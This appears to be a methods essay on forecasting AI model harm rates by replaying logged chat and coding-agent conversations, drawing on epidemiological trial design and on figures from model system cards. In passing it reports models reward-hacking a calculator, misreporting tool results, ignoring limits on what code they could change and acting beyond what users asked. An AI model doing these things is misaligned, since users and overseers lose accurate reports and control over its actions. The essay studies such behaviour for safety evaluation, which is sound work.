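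The way prompts are selected can skew a comparison between models. The card for GPT-Live, a voice model from July 2026, reports results on production prompts that OpenAI chose around the weaknesses of its earlier voice models. Higher scores are better. GPT-Live scored 0.97 on illicit behavior, against 0.74 for the main older model, and 0.96 against 0.89 on self-harm. Some of that gain may come from the choice of prompts. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live scored lower, 0.82 against 0.88. If that difference is not due to chance, it is more informative than the gains, because prompts chosen this way should favor the new model.

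### Turns, conversations and users

Even when a log is free of such selection, the estimated harm rate depends on whether the evaluator samples turns, conversations or users. Williams and colleagues sampled turns. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than the only message in a short one. For another analysis, they took up to six messages from each of roughly 130,000 users, which keeps the heaviest users from dominating the sample.

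Chatbot use is uneven enough for this choice to matter. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, report that the middle half of their participants had from 15 to 193 conversations each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* attributes 125,495 of the 4.7 million conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, to 300 of its 2.6 million users.

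Some heavy "users" may not be individual people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used the same collection, could identify users only by a scrambled form of their internet address. To remove likely shared networks, it discarded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. An evaluator has to decide whether to include such traffic in the denominator. Conversations from an office that shares one address probably belong there, but a script that sends the same request thousands of times adds little to an estimate of what people experience.

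The way turns are sampled affects the harm rate. Suppose a service has 100 heavy users with 900 turns each and 1,000 light users with 10 turns each. The candidate gives 10 harmful responses per 100,000 turns to heavy users, who have learned to ask clear questions, and 100 per 100,000 to light users. Sampling turns uniformly gives a rate of 19 per 100,000, because heavy users supply 90% of the turns. If the evaluator instead picks a user at random and then one of that user's turns, the rate is about 92 per 100,000. The first rate is the share of all the service's responses that are harmful, and the second is the average of its users' individual harm rates. Neither rate measures the share of users who ever receive a harmful response.

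An evaluator who has sampled turns can still estimate the second figure by giving each turn a weight of one divided by the number of eligible turns from that user. The same idea works for any target population that the evaluator can describe in terms of recorded groups. If $\pi_k$ is the share of group $k$ in the target population and $\hat r_k$ is the replay rate in that group, then

$$\hat r_{\text{target}} = \sum_k \pi_k\,\hat r_k.$$

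This is equivalent to weighting each prefix in group $k$ by $\pi_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the group's share of the sample. Suppose a sample of 100,000 prefixes is 30% from free accounts and 70% from paid ones, with replay rates of 40 and 10 per 100,000. The unweighted rate is 19 per 100,000. If free accounts supply 75% of the traffic the company wants to describe, each prefix from a free account gets a weight of 2.5 and each prefix from a paid account gets about 0.36, and the rate becomes 32.5 per 100,000.

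Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more on a smaller part of the sample. Noma's software therefore reports an effective sample size. The 100,000 prefixes in this example are equivalent to about 51,000 equally weighted ones under the usual formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

Sometimes messages need to be weighted because of how they were stored. Chatterji and colleagues drew their messages from a table that was already a sample, and its sampling rate had changed over time. They therefore adjusted the weights to match the total number of messages sent. Otherwise, days on which the table had kept a larger fraction of messages would have counted too much.

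Getting the population wrong has measurable consequences in medicine. The systematic review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) found that emulations agreed less well with the matching trials when their populations differed more in age and sex. In two emulations based on records of American veterans and Medicare patients, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and the results differed from the trial's by more than chance would readily explain.

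Reweighting can correct a group's share of the sample only if the log identifies the group and contains some of its conversations. If the sample has no conversations with attachments, reweighting cannot account for them. The method also assumes that, within each group, the included users resemble the missing ones, which may not hold because free users who share their data may ask very different things from free users who refuse.

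### A recent window or a long one

The evaluator must also decide how far back to go. A long window covers more seasons and unusual events, while a short, recent one is closer to the interactions the candidate will handle. A large service can get enough prefixes from even a short window. Chatterji and colleagues count about 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, so a single day could supply enough for any replay. A small service may need months of data.

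The mix of requests can change substantially within a year. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing tasks fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then fell back but stayed above their earlier level. Logs from that whole year would have reflected a mix of requests that was already out of date.

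Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later suspected that more recent ones would have been better. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 used GPT-5.2 prefixes from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026, and they measured GPT-5.4's real traffic from March 12 to 26. Even the newest prefixes were therefore 40 days old when the measurement period began. The prefix window also included Christmas and New Year, when people may well use a chatbot differently.

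Their suspicion rests on a comparison of how much each category's harm rate varied from week to week while one model was in service and how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments, so in a typical category the choice of week could matter more than the choice of model. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes came with new models.

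Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every chat, and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Recent prefixes should give better forecasts if weekly rates changed because users brought different requests. But if the rates changed because new instructions altered the old model's answers, the requests may have stayed the same, and recent prefixes may have no advantage because replay discards the old final answer. Chance probably contributes to the weekly changes as well. The sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations covers seven weeks, or under 30,000 conversations a week, which would include only one or two self-harm cases at the rate of 5 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues report.

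An evaluator could separate these explanations by replaying equal-sized samples of prefixes from each week with the same model and system prompt. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the prefixes, and its size would show how quickly a log becomes outdated.

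## Time zero: the point at which the old response is removed

After deciding which users, products and weeks the log should cover, the evaluator chooses the message in each conversation after which the candidate model takes over. Time zero is the moment after that message and before any response to it. At time zero, the evaluator checks that the prefix (the conversation up to that point) is eligible, assigns it to a model and starts counting harmful responses.

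Nothing that Y produced after time zero may stay in the prefix. If Y searched the web before answering, its queries and the pages it found must be removed along with the answer. Otherwise the candidate starts from pages that Y chose, and the replay can't show whether the candidate would have searched badly or not at all. Edited messages are harder to handle. If a user dislikes Y's answer and goes back to reword her question, and the log keeps only the new wording, the original request is missing because of how Y answered it.

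### Immortal time

The best-known error in placing time zero involves "immortal time", a period of follow-up in which nobody in a group can have the outcome under study, such as death, because of how the researchers built the group. Hansford and colleagues describe a comparison of surgery with no surgery for older people with lung cancer. Follow-up starts at diagnosis, but surgery may come up to six months later, so a patient's group isn't yet known at diagnosis.

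In a hypothetical study, 500 patients are scheduled for surgery at six months and 500 are not, and 100 in each group die before then. If a researcher instead groups patients by whether they had surgery, the surgery group has 400 patients and no early deaths, while the other group has 600 patients and 200 early deaths. Surgery appears to prevent early death entirely, even though all these deaths occurred before anyone had an operation.

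Errors of this kind can be large. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparently large benefit. When the same researchers followed the design of an actual trial, they got 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

In the surgery example, later events decide which group a patient joins, but they can also decide who is in the study at all. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, imagine a study of whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. It follows scientists from the publication of their discovery but leaves out everyone who died before 75. If the prize does lengthen life, some frail winners will have reached 75 because of it, while the non-winners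 who reached 75 had to be robust enough to do so without it. The comparison then understates the benefit. Starting the count at 75 doesn't solve the problem, because the same people are still missing. According to the abstract of *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time*, the bias comes from the selection or misclassification that created the immortal time, although the name "immortal time bias" suggests that the immortal time itself is the cause.

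Both errors can occur with chat logs. Suppose a service lets users switch from Y to X partway through a chat, and an analyst counts a chat as X's if X answered any of it. A user who leaves in disgust after Y's second answer never gets the chance to switch, so the analyst always counts her chat against Y. This is the surgery error, and replay avoids it because the evaluator decides which model answers each prefix.

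Replay does not prevent the second error. Evaluators can still make it by keeping only "complete" conversations, or by replaying the third message only from chats that later reached a tenth.

### Choosing the message

Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly, so each eligible message had the same chance of selection whatever happened after it. Hansford and colleagues describe a similar approach for patients who become eligible several times. Using one eligible time picked at random is in principle unbiased, because it relies only on information from that time, but it wastes data.

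Sampling a conversation first and then one of its messages, as Chatterji and colleagues did, favors messages from short conversations, and how long a conversation lasts depends partly on how Y answered.

Another common choice for time zero is the user's last message. In OpenAI's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and generated a new final response for each. This is convenient because there are no later turns to remove. But a message is the last one only because the user stopped writing after reading the old response to it.

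The resulting bias can go in either direction, as the following analysis shows. It is an application of the framework and not a finding from either study. Let $e_Y(h)$ be the probability that the user leaves after Y answers prefix $h$. Taking last messages amounts to weighting every prefix by this probability, so the expected difference from a uniform sample is

$$r_{\text{last}} - r_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(e_Y(h),\, q_X(h)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e_Y(h)\big]},$$

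where $q_X(h)$ is again the candidate's probability of a harmful response, and the covariance and average run over all prefixes in the log. The last-message rate is too high if users tend to leave after the messages on which the candidate is more likely to fail, and too low if they tend to leave after safe ones.

Suppose that 2% of messages are borderline requests, which Y refuses, and that the candidate answers 1% of these harmfully and no other messages harmfully. The uniform rate is 20 per 100,000. If 60% of users leave after a refusal but only 20% after any other answer, borderline requests make up 5.8% of last messages, and the last-message rate is about 58 per 100,000. But many chats end with "thanks, that's all", which hardly any model answers harmfully. In a log full of such endings, the last-message rate would be below 20 per 100,000.

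Replaying the last user message instead of a random one probably has a limited effect for WildChat, because about 67% of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had one or two user messages. When there is only one, both methods pick the same message. The WildChat forecasts were less accurate than those from recent production logs, but the conversations were two to three years older than current use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of message choice. Replaying both the last message and a random one from the same conversations would measure that effect with little compute.

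Replaying the message just before a complaint or a flag is riskier still. The user complained because of what Y wrote, so this method selects cases where Y failed, and the results are subject to regression to the mean. The estimated harm rate will usually be too high for all traffic, because these prefixes are difficult. It could be too low for harms such as flattery, which users may welcome rather than complain about.

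How an evaluator can use a flag depends on when it was set. If an automatic filter flags a user's message before any model has answered, the flag exists at time zero, and the evaluator can use it to define a narrower population, such as "messages that the filter flagged as medical". If the filter flags the old response, using the flag means selecting on Y's behavior.

### Conversations that the old model kept going

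Even a uniform sample contains only the conversations that continued under Y. Suppose people ask for help with extreme dieting in 10,000 conversations, and 2,000 of these reach a tenth message under Y. The evaluator replays the candidate on those 2,000 prefixes, and it gives a harmful response to 5% of them, or 100. But suppose the candidate would have ended three quarters of these 2,000 conversations earlier, perhaps by declining firmly at the third message and suggesting a doctor. Only 500 would then reach a tenth message in real use. At the same 5% failure rate, they would produce 25 harmful responses, so the replay count is four times too high.

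Whether this is an error depends on when the target trial starts. If X takes over from Y at the tenth message, the chat has already reached that message when the trial starts, and 5% is the right answer. If X handles the chat from the beginning, assignment happens at the first message, and reaching the tenth message becomes an eligibility criterion applied after assignment, like surviving to 75 in the Nobel study.

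Goncalves and Suzuki (2025) analyze this kind of bias in *Immortal time bias from selection* using principal stratification, which sorts people by what would happen to them under each treatment. In the dieting example, 500 conversations would reach a tenth message under either model, 1,500 only under Y, and 8,000 under neither. The log shows which 2,000 conversations reached a tenth message under Y, but not which 500 of them would also have reached it under the other model.

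Goncalves and Suzuki note that experiments can have this bias too. Suppose the service randomly assigns 10,000 such conversations to each model and then compares only those that reach a tenth message. Y has 2,000 of these and responds harmfully to 5% of the tenth messages, or 100. X has 500, which may well come from the most determined users, and responds harmfully to 10%, or 50. X looks twice as dangerous as Y in this comparison, although it produced half as many harmful responses at the tenth message from the same number of assigned conversations.

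The replay can also underestimate harm. If users enjoy talking to the candidate more than to Y, and 4,000 of the 10,000 conversations reach a tenth message, a 5% failure rate gives 200 harmful responses, of which the replay found only half. Underestimation is more worrying for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance, because a model that encourages dependence also tends to lengthen the conversations in which it does so.

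An evaluator can show the problem by reporting failure rates from replay by message number. The expected number of failures at message $t$, per conversation started, is the share of conversations that reach message $t$ multiplied by the failure rate there. Replay estimates the failure rate for X but takes the share of conversations from Y (20% at the tenth message in the example, when it should be 5%). A small live release would show how long people talk to X, and the evaluator could then replace Y's shares with X's. The failure rates may also need correcting, since the people who keep talking to X may differ from those who kept talking to Y.

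### Every message as a new trial

Most conversations contain several messages that could serve as time zero, and using only one wastes the others. Epidemiologists avoid the same waste by running a sequence of nested trials, as in the re-analysis of the Nurses' Health Study. They recheck eligibility at each step, perhaps every month, so someone who doesn't start treatment in January can enter again in February with a new time zero.

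Hansford and colleagues give an example with statins. An earlier analysis found that people who took statins for more than four years had far lower odds of lung cancer than non-users (odds ratio 0.23). It sorted people by how long they ended up taking the drug and included people who were already taking it. A later study used sequential trials to compare starters with non-starters and found essentially no effect on cancer (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.99 to 1.05). Su, Rezvani and colleagues (2024) write in *TrialEmulation* that sequential trials are most attractive when few people start treatment at any one time, or when a single trial would contain few outcomes.

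The approach suits replay because harmful responses are also rare. A chat with twelve user messages can enter twelve times, first with only the opening message and finally with everything through the last one. Replay has an advantage over medical studies because every user message in a log remains available to every model, while a patient usually stops entering new trials once she starts the treatment. An evaluator with 10,000 conversations averaging five user messages has 50,000 prefixes.

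Those 50,000 prefixes carry less information than 50,000 unrelated ones. The twelve prefixes from one chat share a user, a topic and much of their text, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. For the same reason, Noma treats the original individual, rather than each trial entry, as the independent unit.

Suppose the candidate fails on 50 of the 50,000 prefixes, a rate of 100 per 100,000. If the failures are independent, the standard error is about 14 per 100,000. But if they all come from ten conversations in which the candidate failed at every one of five messages, the evaluator has effectively observed ten events. The standard error is then about 32 per 100,000, and an approximate 95% interval widens from 72–128 to 38–162. In this extreme case the extra prefixes add no precision, because one random message from each of the 10,000 conversations would give about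 the same standard error with a fifth of the computation.

Real logs will fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to get accurate error bars is the cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times to see how much it varies. If the log identifies users, drawing all of a user's conversations together is better, since one person may raise the same dangerous topic in several chats. Su and colleagues' software instead uses a "robust sandwich" formula, which allows for correlation between entries from the same person. Williams and colleagues use Bernoulli standard errors, which treat every response as independent. That makes little difference if few of the sampled messages share a conversation or a user, but it would be a mistake in a replay that used every message.

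Nested trials also change the population that the estimate describes. In *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios*, Ke, Cui and colleagues (2026) state that their target population consists of eligible entries, not unique individuals. In *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with a liver disease that could only get worse. In one version, treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by half for mild disease but by only a tenth for severe disease. Because later entries came from sicker patients, the sequential analyses showed less benefit than a trial that enrolled everyone at the first visit. When the treatment worked equally well at every stage, the results of the two designs agreed.

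Later messages in a chat are a bit like later visits. If a candidate's safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer, replaying every message will give a higher harm rate than replaying only opening messages, and each rate can be correct for its own population. Wiener and colleagues removed the corresponding discrepancy by reweighting their entries to match the mix of severity at the first visit, but they lost most or all of the added precision. An evaluator who reweights prefixes by message number should expect a similar loss of precision.

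### Time zero for agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions, such as reading files and running commands, between one user message and the next. Time zero can therefore fall either right after the user's instruction, before the agent has acted, or partway through the task, after the source model has taken some actions.

Starting at the user's instruction is closer to real use, because the candidate chooses its own actions and any harm along the way counts. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues kept the earlier part of each session and had the candidate carry out the whole final turn, including its tool calls. Using the final turn raises the same concern as using the last message of a chat, since the user may have ended the session because of what the old agent did. This design also takes a lot of work, because the evaluator must supply a believable result for every action the candidate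 takes.

Starting mid-task takes less compute and lets the evaluator study a particular kind of situation. Suppose the old agent, asked to tidy up a code repository, finds at its fortieth action that it lacks permission to delete a folder. An evaluator can hand the session to the candidate at that point and see whether it asks the user or looks for a way around the restriction. This tests how the candidate behaves in a situation that another model created. A more careful candidate might have asked about permissions at the start and avoided the problem, while a clumsier one might have deleted something else by its tenth action.

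The evaluator can also let later information influence the choice of time zero. Stopping a run just before the old agent deleted the wrong folder is not legitimate, because the evaluator found that moment by looking at what Y did next. The evaluator can legitimately stop every run where the agent first gets a permission error, since that error is already in the prefix.

The two starting points also give rates in different units, one per action and the other per task. If each action carries an independent 0.1% chance of harm, a replay of single actions gives a rate of 100 per 100,000 actions. A task of 200 actions then has about an 18% chance of at least one harmful action, since $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$. But actions within a task aren't independent, because one bad decision often leads to others, so the evaluator can't reliably convert the rate per action into a rate per task. To measure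 the rate per task, the evaluator has to run whole tasks from the start.

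## Comparison arms: what the candidate model is compared with

At time zero, the evaluator gives each prefix to one or more arms, which are the systems or configurations under comparison. One arm is enough to forecast X's harm rate. But a company that expects unsafe medication advice in 40 of every 100,000 turns will also want to know whether that rate is higher or lower than its current one. It can measure the current rate in several ways, which can give quite different results.

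### What makes up an arm

To define an arm, the evaluator has to record the model's name, the version of its weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, any filters that check messages or responses, and any rules that route some messages to a different model.

Settings alone can change how the same weights perform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra parallel computation. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges the setting could change the risk.

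System prompts can also distort the comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained earlier models on a single policy for when to ask the user for confirmation while operating a computer, but trained GPT-5.4 to follow whatever confirmation policy the system message contains. Leaving out that message therefore removes a safeguard from GPT-5.4 that the older model has in its weights. Giving both arms the same prompt isolates the effect of the weights, but a release decision depends on how the two products compare, which requires giving each model the prompt it would have in deployment.

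Each arm also needs a date, because the same model's score can change between reports. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about nonviolent illicit behavior, GPT-5.1 scored 0.837 in the March 2026 card and 0.990 in the April one. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest version of each older model and that scores vary somewhat. Comparing GPT-5.5's April score of 0.993 with GPT-5.1's March score would suggest a large improvement, although the two models' April scores are almost identical.

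### The model alone or the whole system

When a deployment uses filters and routing, the intention-to-treat rate for X covers everything its users receive, while the per-protocol rate covers what X itself would write.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X would write 50 unsafe answers in 100,000 turns. A filter catches 40 of them, along with 160 harmless answers. It sends the 200 messages that prompted these answers to an older model, which answers 10 of them unsafely.

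| What the evaluator counts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Everything X writes, before the filter | 50 |
| Everything users receive | 20 |
| Only those of X's answers that pass the filter | 10 |

If the current model Y gives 40 unsafe answers per 100,000 and has no filter, X is less safe than Y as a model, but the product that contains X is safer. The figure of 10 is misleading for comparing either the models or the products, because the filter has removed the messages that X handled worst. Medical researchers make the same mistake if they exclude patients who stopped taking a drug, since the drug may have made those patients ill.

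OpenAI's system cards report replay rates for the model alone. The GPT-5.5 card estimates that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in production because other safety layers operate there. The model-only rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether training made the model safer, and it doesn't change when someone adjusts a safety filter. But if the filter works, the model-only rate overstates how often users see violations.

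The gap between the two rates can also change between releases. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. OpenAI also lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. A comparison of whole systems would include the effect of the stricter safeguards, but a replay that ends after one response would miss anything the user obtained by retrying.

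### Four possible comparisons

An evaluator who has replayed X on Y's prefixes can compare the result with three figures for Y. After X's release, the evaluator can also compare the two models' production rates.

| Comparison | Contexts | Environment | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's replay with Y's replay on the same prefixes | Same | Same | The models |
| X's replay with Y's old answers to those prefixes | Same | Replay against live | The models and the replay environment |
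| X's replay with Y's production rate | Similar at best | Replay against live | The models, the replay environment and the choice of sample |
| X's production rate with Y's from an earlier period | Different | Live in both, though settings may change | The models and anything else that changed |

Of these comparisons, only replaying both models holds the context and environment fixed. OpenAI did this for coding agents before releasing GPT-5.5. It took prefixes from its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 and with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, replayed each with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and graded the final turn for severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misalignment in several categories, nearly always at low severity. Both models had a severity-3 rate of 0.01%, and neither reached severity 4. OpenAI explains that replay avoids the shifts in usage that affect such rates when it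 monitors real traffic.

Faults in a shared environment can still affect the two models differently. In the ChatGPT replays, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives and might affect the two models differently. The prefixes can also favor one model, because Y continues from its own replies while X continues from Y's. Mixing prefixes from both models, as OpenAI did for the coding agents, reduces this problem, and reporting rates separately by prefix source would show how large it is.

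Reusing Y's logged answers avoids replaying Y. The contexts still match, but Y answered real users with live tools, while X answers in a reconstruction. The GPT-5.4 card appears to make this comparison. Its figures imply a harassment rate of 55.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 46.6 for GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's data, a fall of 17%.

Some of that fall may have come from the replay itself. In a later analysis with a revised pipeline, Williams and colleagues put GPT-5.2's production rate for harassment at 56.0 per 100,000. Their appendix also gives a rate of 37.6, which appears to come from replaying GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes. If so, the rate fell by a third with no change of model. GPT-5.4's production rate turned out to be 63.4, higher than GPT-5.2's.

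Y's production rate is a convenient comparison because a company may already monitor it, but it may cover different weeks or products than the replay, or use a different grader. For disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2, the GPT-5.4 card implies a rate of 59.5 per 100,000, while Williams and colleagues report 88.7. A new model with a replay rate of 70 per 100,000 would look worse than GPT-5.2 by the first figure and better by the second.

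Comparing the production rates of X and Y requires no replay, and both rates come from real use. But X's rate can be measured only after X is released, and the comparison does not separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of changes in users, requests, tools and system prompts.

A replay can help explain a difference between production rates. Williams and colleagues track how often a model misstates what its tools returned or invents results from them. The rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, the rate was 198.2, so new kinds of requests probably did not cause the increase. Replaying GPT-5.2 on the same prefixes would help rule out the possibility that the replay environment inflated the count.

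### Analyzing pairs of responses

When both models answer the same prefixes, the evaluator should analyze the results in pairs. Suppose the company from the earlier example replays X and Y on its 100,000 prefixes, and the grader marks 40 of X's responses and 60 of Y's as unsafe. A table of pairs (again with invented numbers) shows how far these overlap:

| | Y's response unsafe | Y's response safe | Total |
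|---|---|---|---|
| **X's response unsafe** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **X's response safe** | 35 | 99,925 | 99,960 |
| **Total** | 60 | 99,940 | 100,000 |

The models received the same label on 99,950 prefixes, which therefore contribute nothing to the difference between them. The evidence about which model is safer comes from the 50 discordant pairs, in which one response is unsafe and the other is safe. If the models had the same overall rate, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With $b$ pairs in which only X was unsafe and $c$ in which only Y was, the statistic is

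$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(15-35)^2}{50} = 8.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.005. An exact calculation, which treats the 50 pairs as coin tosses, gives about 0.007 and is safer when there are few discordant pairs. With only five, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06.

Pairing also makes the estimated difference more precise. X has 20 fewer unsafe responses per 100,000 than Y, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{15+35} \approx 7.1$, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 fewer. If the evaluator treated the two sets of responses as unrelated, the standard error would be $\sqrt{40+60} = 10$, and the interval would run from 0.4 to 40 fewer. The gain comes from the 25 prefixes where both models failed, and pairing would have made almost no difference if there had been none.

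The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If some users supply many prefixes, the evaluator can resample whole users, as with a single replay rate. Testing 20 categories at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average if the models did not differ in any of them. The test also does not account for severity, so X could pass with 15 life-threatening answers against Y's 35 minor lapses.

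Someone should therefore read the discordant pairs, and 50 is few enough to read in full. OpenAI did something similar with its coding-agent replay, although it grouped all flagged sessions by the user's situation and the model's action. In some of the groups that grew significantly, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

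A single discordant pair is weak evidence that the models differ, though, because responses are partly random. To check whether they differ on a particular prefix, the evaluator has to run both models on it several more times and exclude the original responses from the count. Including those responses would distort the result through regression to the mean.

### Replaying a model on its own conversations

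In same-model replay, a model answers prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the mix of contexts are the same as in real use, so the replay rate should differ from the production rate only by chance. This makes same-model replay a negative control, a comparison whose true difference is zero, and a gap too large to be chance means the replay environment has a fault. Before X's release, the evaluator can run this check only for Y, by comparing r(Y→Y) with r(Y). After release, the evaluator can also run it for X, using X's own conversations.

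Williams and colleagues used the post-release version to find out why their forecasts had missed. The forecast error, as a ratio, is r(X→Y)/r(X). Multiplying and dividing by r(X→X) and then taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \log\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} + \log\frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The terms on the right are the prefix shift and environment error from the earlier formula, written as ratios instead of differences. The first compares two replays of X in the same environment, one on Y's old prefixes and one on prefixes from X's own deployment. The two sets of prefixes differ in what users asked and in which model wrote the earlier replies. The second compares X in replay with X in deployment on the same mix of contexts.

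On a log scale, a forecast of twice the true rate and a forecast of half the true rate have errors of the same size. A log scale also allows comparisons across categories with very different frequencies, which ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 in production.

For GPT-5.4, environment error accounted for most of the largest misses. The worst was calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a realized rate of 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues report that with perfect environment fidelity, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Prefix shift can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used in production.

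This is encouraging for replay, since a developer can fix its own software but can't control what people ask. But the result comes from a single release, about three months after the previous one, and both models were used in the same kind of product. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

When a harm is so rare that two replays each produce only about ten harmful responses, chance alone could make the ratio of their rates anything from about 0.4 to 2.4. Some of the 2.5× may therefore be due to chance, depending on which category it came from.

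Same-model replay has had better results for coding agents. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its employees' GPT-5.4 coding sessions, using simulated tools, the replayed misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the real rates. This is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass if the error bars are wide. Reporting the ratio of the replayed rate to the real rate, r(X→X)/r(X), with its interval would show how large an error the test could have missed.

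### When errors cancel

The two terms in the decomposition can have opposite signs, as in the earlier medication forecast. In the following invented cases, all rates are per 100,000:

| | r(X→Y) | r(X→X) | r(X) | Prefix factor | Environment factor | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors add up** | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Errors cancel** | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

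If the developer fixes the environment in the second case, r(X→X) falls to 40 and the forecast falls to 20, half the true rate. A developer who judged the repair only by forecast accuracy would undo it, even though same-model replay would show that it had worked.

An evaluator could use the source model's replay to correct a forecast before release. If Y's replay rate is only two thirds of its true rate, the evaluator could assume the same ratio for X and multiply X's replay rate by r(Y)/r(Y→Y). Williams and colleagues do not report such a correction, but the rates in their appendix allow a rough check, if the replay figures for each older model are same-model replays. The correction would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the realized 63.4, but lowered the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to about 81, further from the realized 110.2.

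The correction would have improved only about half of the appendix's 27 forecasts, which cover nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. The correction adds two more estimates, each with its own error, and assumes that the environment distorts both models equally. It therefore seems worth using only when the environment error is large and there is some reason to think both models share it.

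Other checks of the environment don't rely on harm rates. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one in which an automated auditor recreates 50 real coding sessions, each from the user's first message, and the recreations are compared with the originals. Because the task is the same in both, a difference in realism likely comes from the simulated setting rather than from an implausible request.

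*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a check that sends the tool calls recorded in a coding session to a rebuilt environment and scores how closely the results match the originals. It needs no new responses from a model. In a calibration set of 143 sessions, 132 environments could be rebuilt and scored. Adjusting the environments in response to these scores raised the average from 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 means every recorded result was reproduced. Such a check can reveal a broken tool even when the overall harm rate happens to match.

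## Rebuilding the tools and setting around a replayed response

A broken tool changes what the candidate model can do in the replay, and so may change how often it does harm. This is the consistency problem mentioned earlier. The treatment in a study has to be the one the researchers want to know about. Doctors could learn little about fresh pills from a trial that used pills weakened by warm storage. Similarly, a replayed response can stand in for a deployed one only if the candidate answers under the same conditions as in deployment.

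Let $q_X(h,e)$ be the probability that X responds harmfully to prefix $h$ in setting $e$, where the setting is everything outside the stored conversation that can affect the response. Consistency requires

$$q_X(h, e_{\text{replay}}) = q_X(h, e_{\text{live}}).$$

The two sides are $q_X(h)$ and $p_X(h)$ from the earlier formulas. They only have to match on average for the harm rate to be accurate, but an evaluator who relies on that is hoping that errors will cancel.

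A fault that affects few messages can still dominate the result. In a hypothetical case, 10% of messages need a web search. When search works, the candidate invents a source in 0.1% of its answers to these messages and 0.01% of its answers to the rest, or 19 per 100,000 overall. If search returns nothing in the replay, and the candidate then invents a source in 1% of the answers that needed search, the replay rate is 109 per 100,000, even though the setting was perfect for the other 90% of messages.

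### What the evaluator has to rebuild

The faults in this table are invented, but each is easy to introduce by accident.

| Part of the setting | Fault in the replay | Likely error in the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The evaluator uses an old version without a new warning about drug doses | Too high |
| Memory of past chats | The candidate lacks earlier chats about a delusion, which it might have reinforced | Too low |
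| Files | A lab report is missing, so the candidate cannot misread it | Too low |
| Search results | Today's pages replace those from the day of the chat, including one that has since corrected a dangerous error | Too low |
| Tool state | A calendar tool finds no account for the user, and the candidate invents her appointments | Too high |
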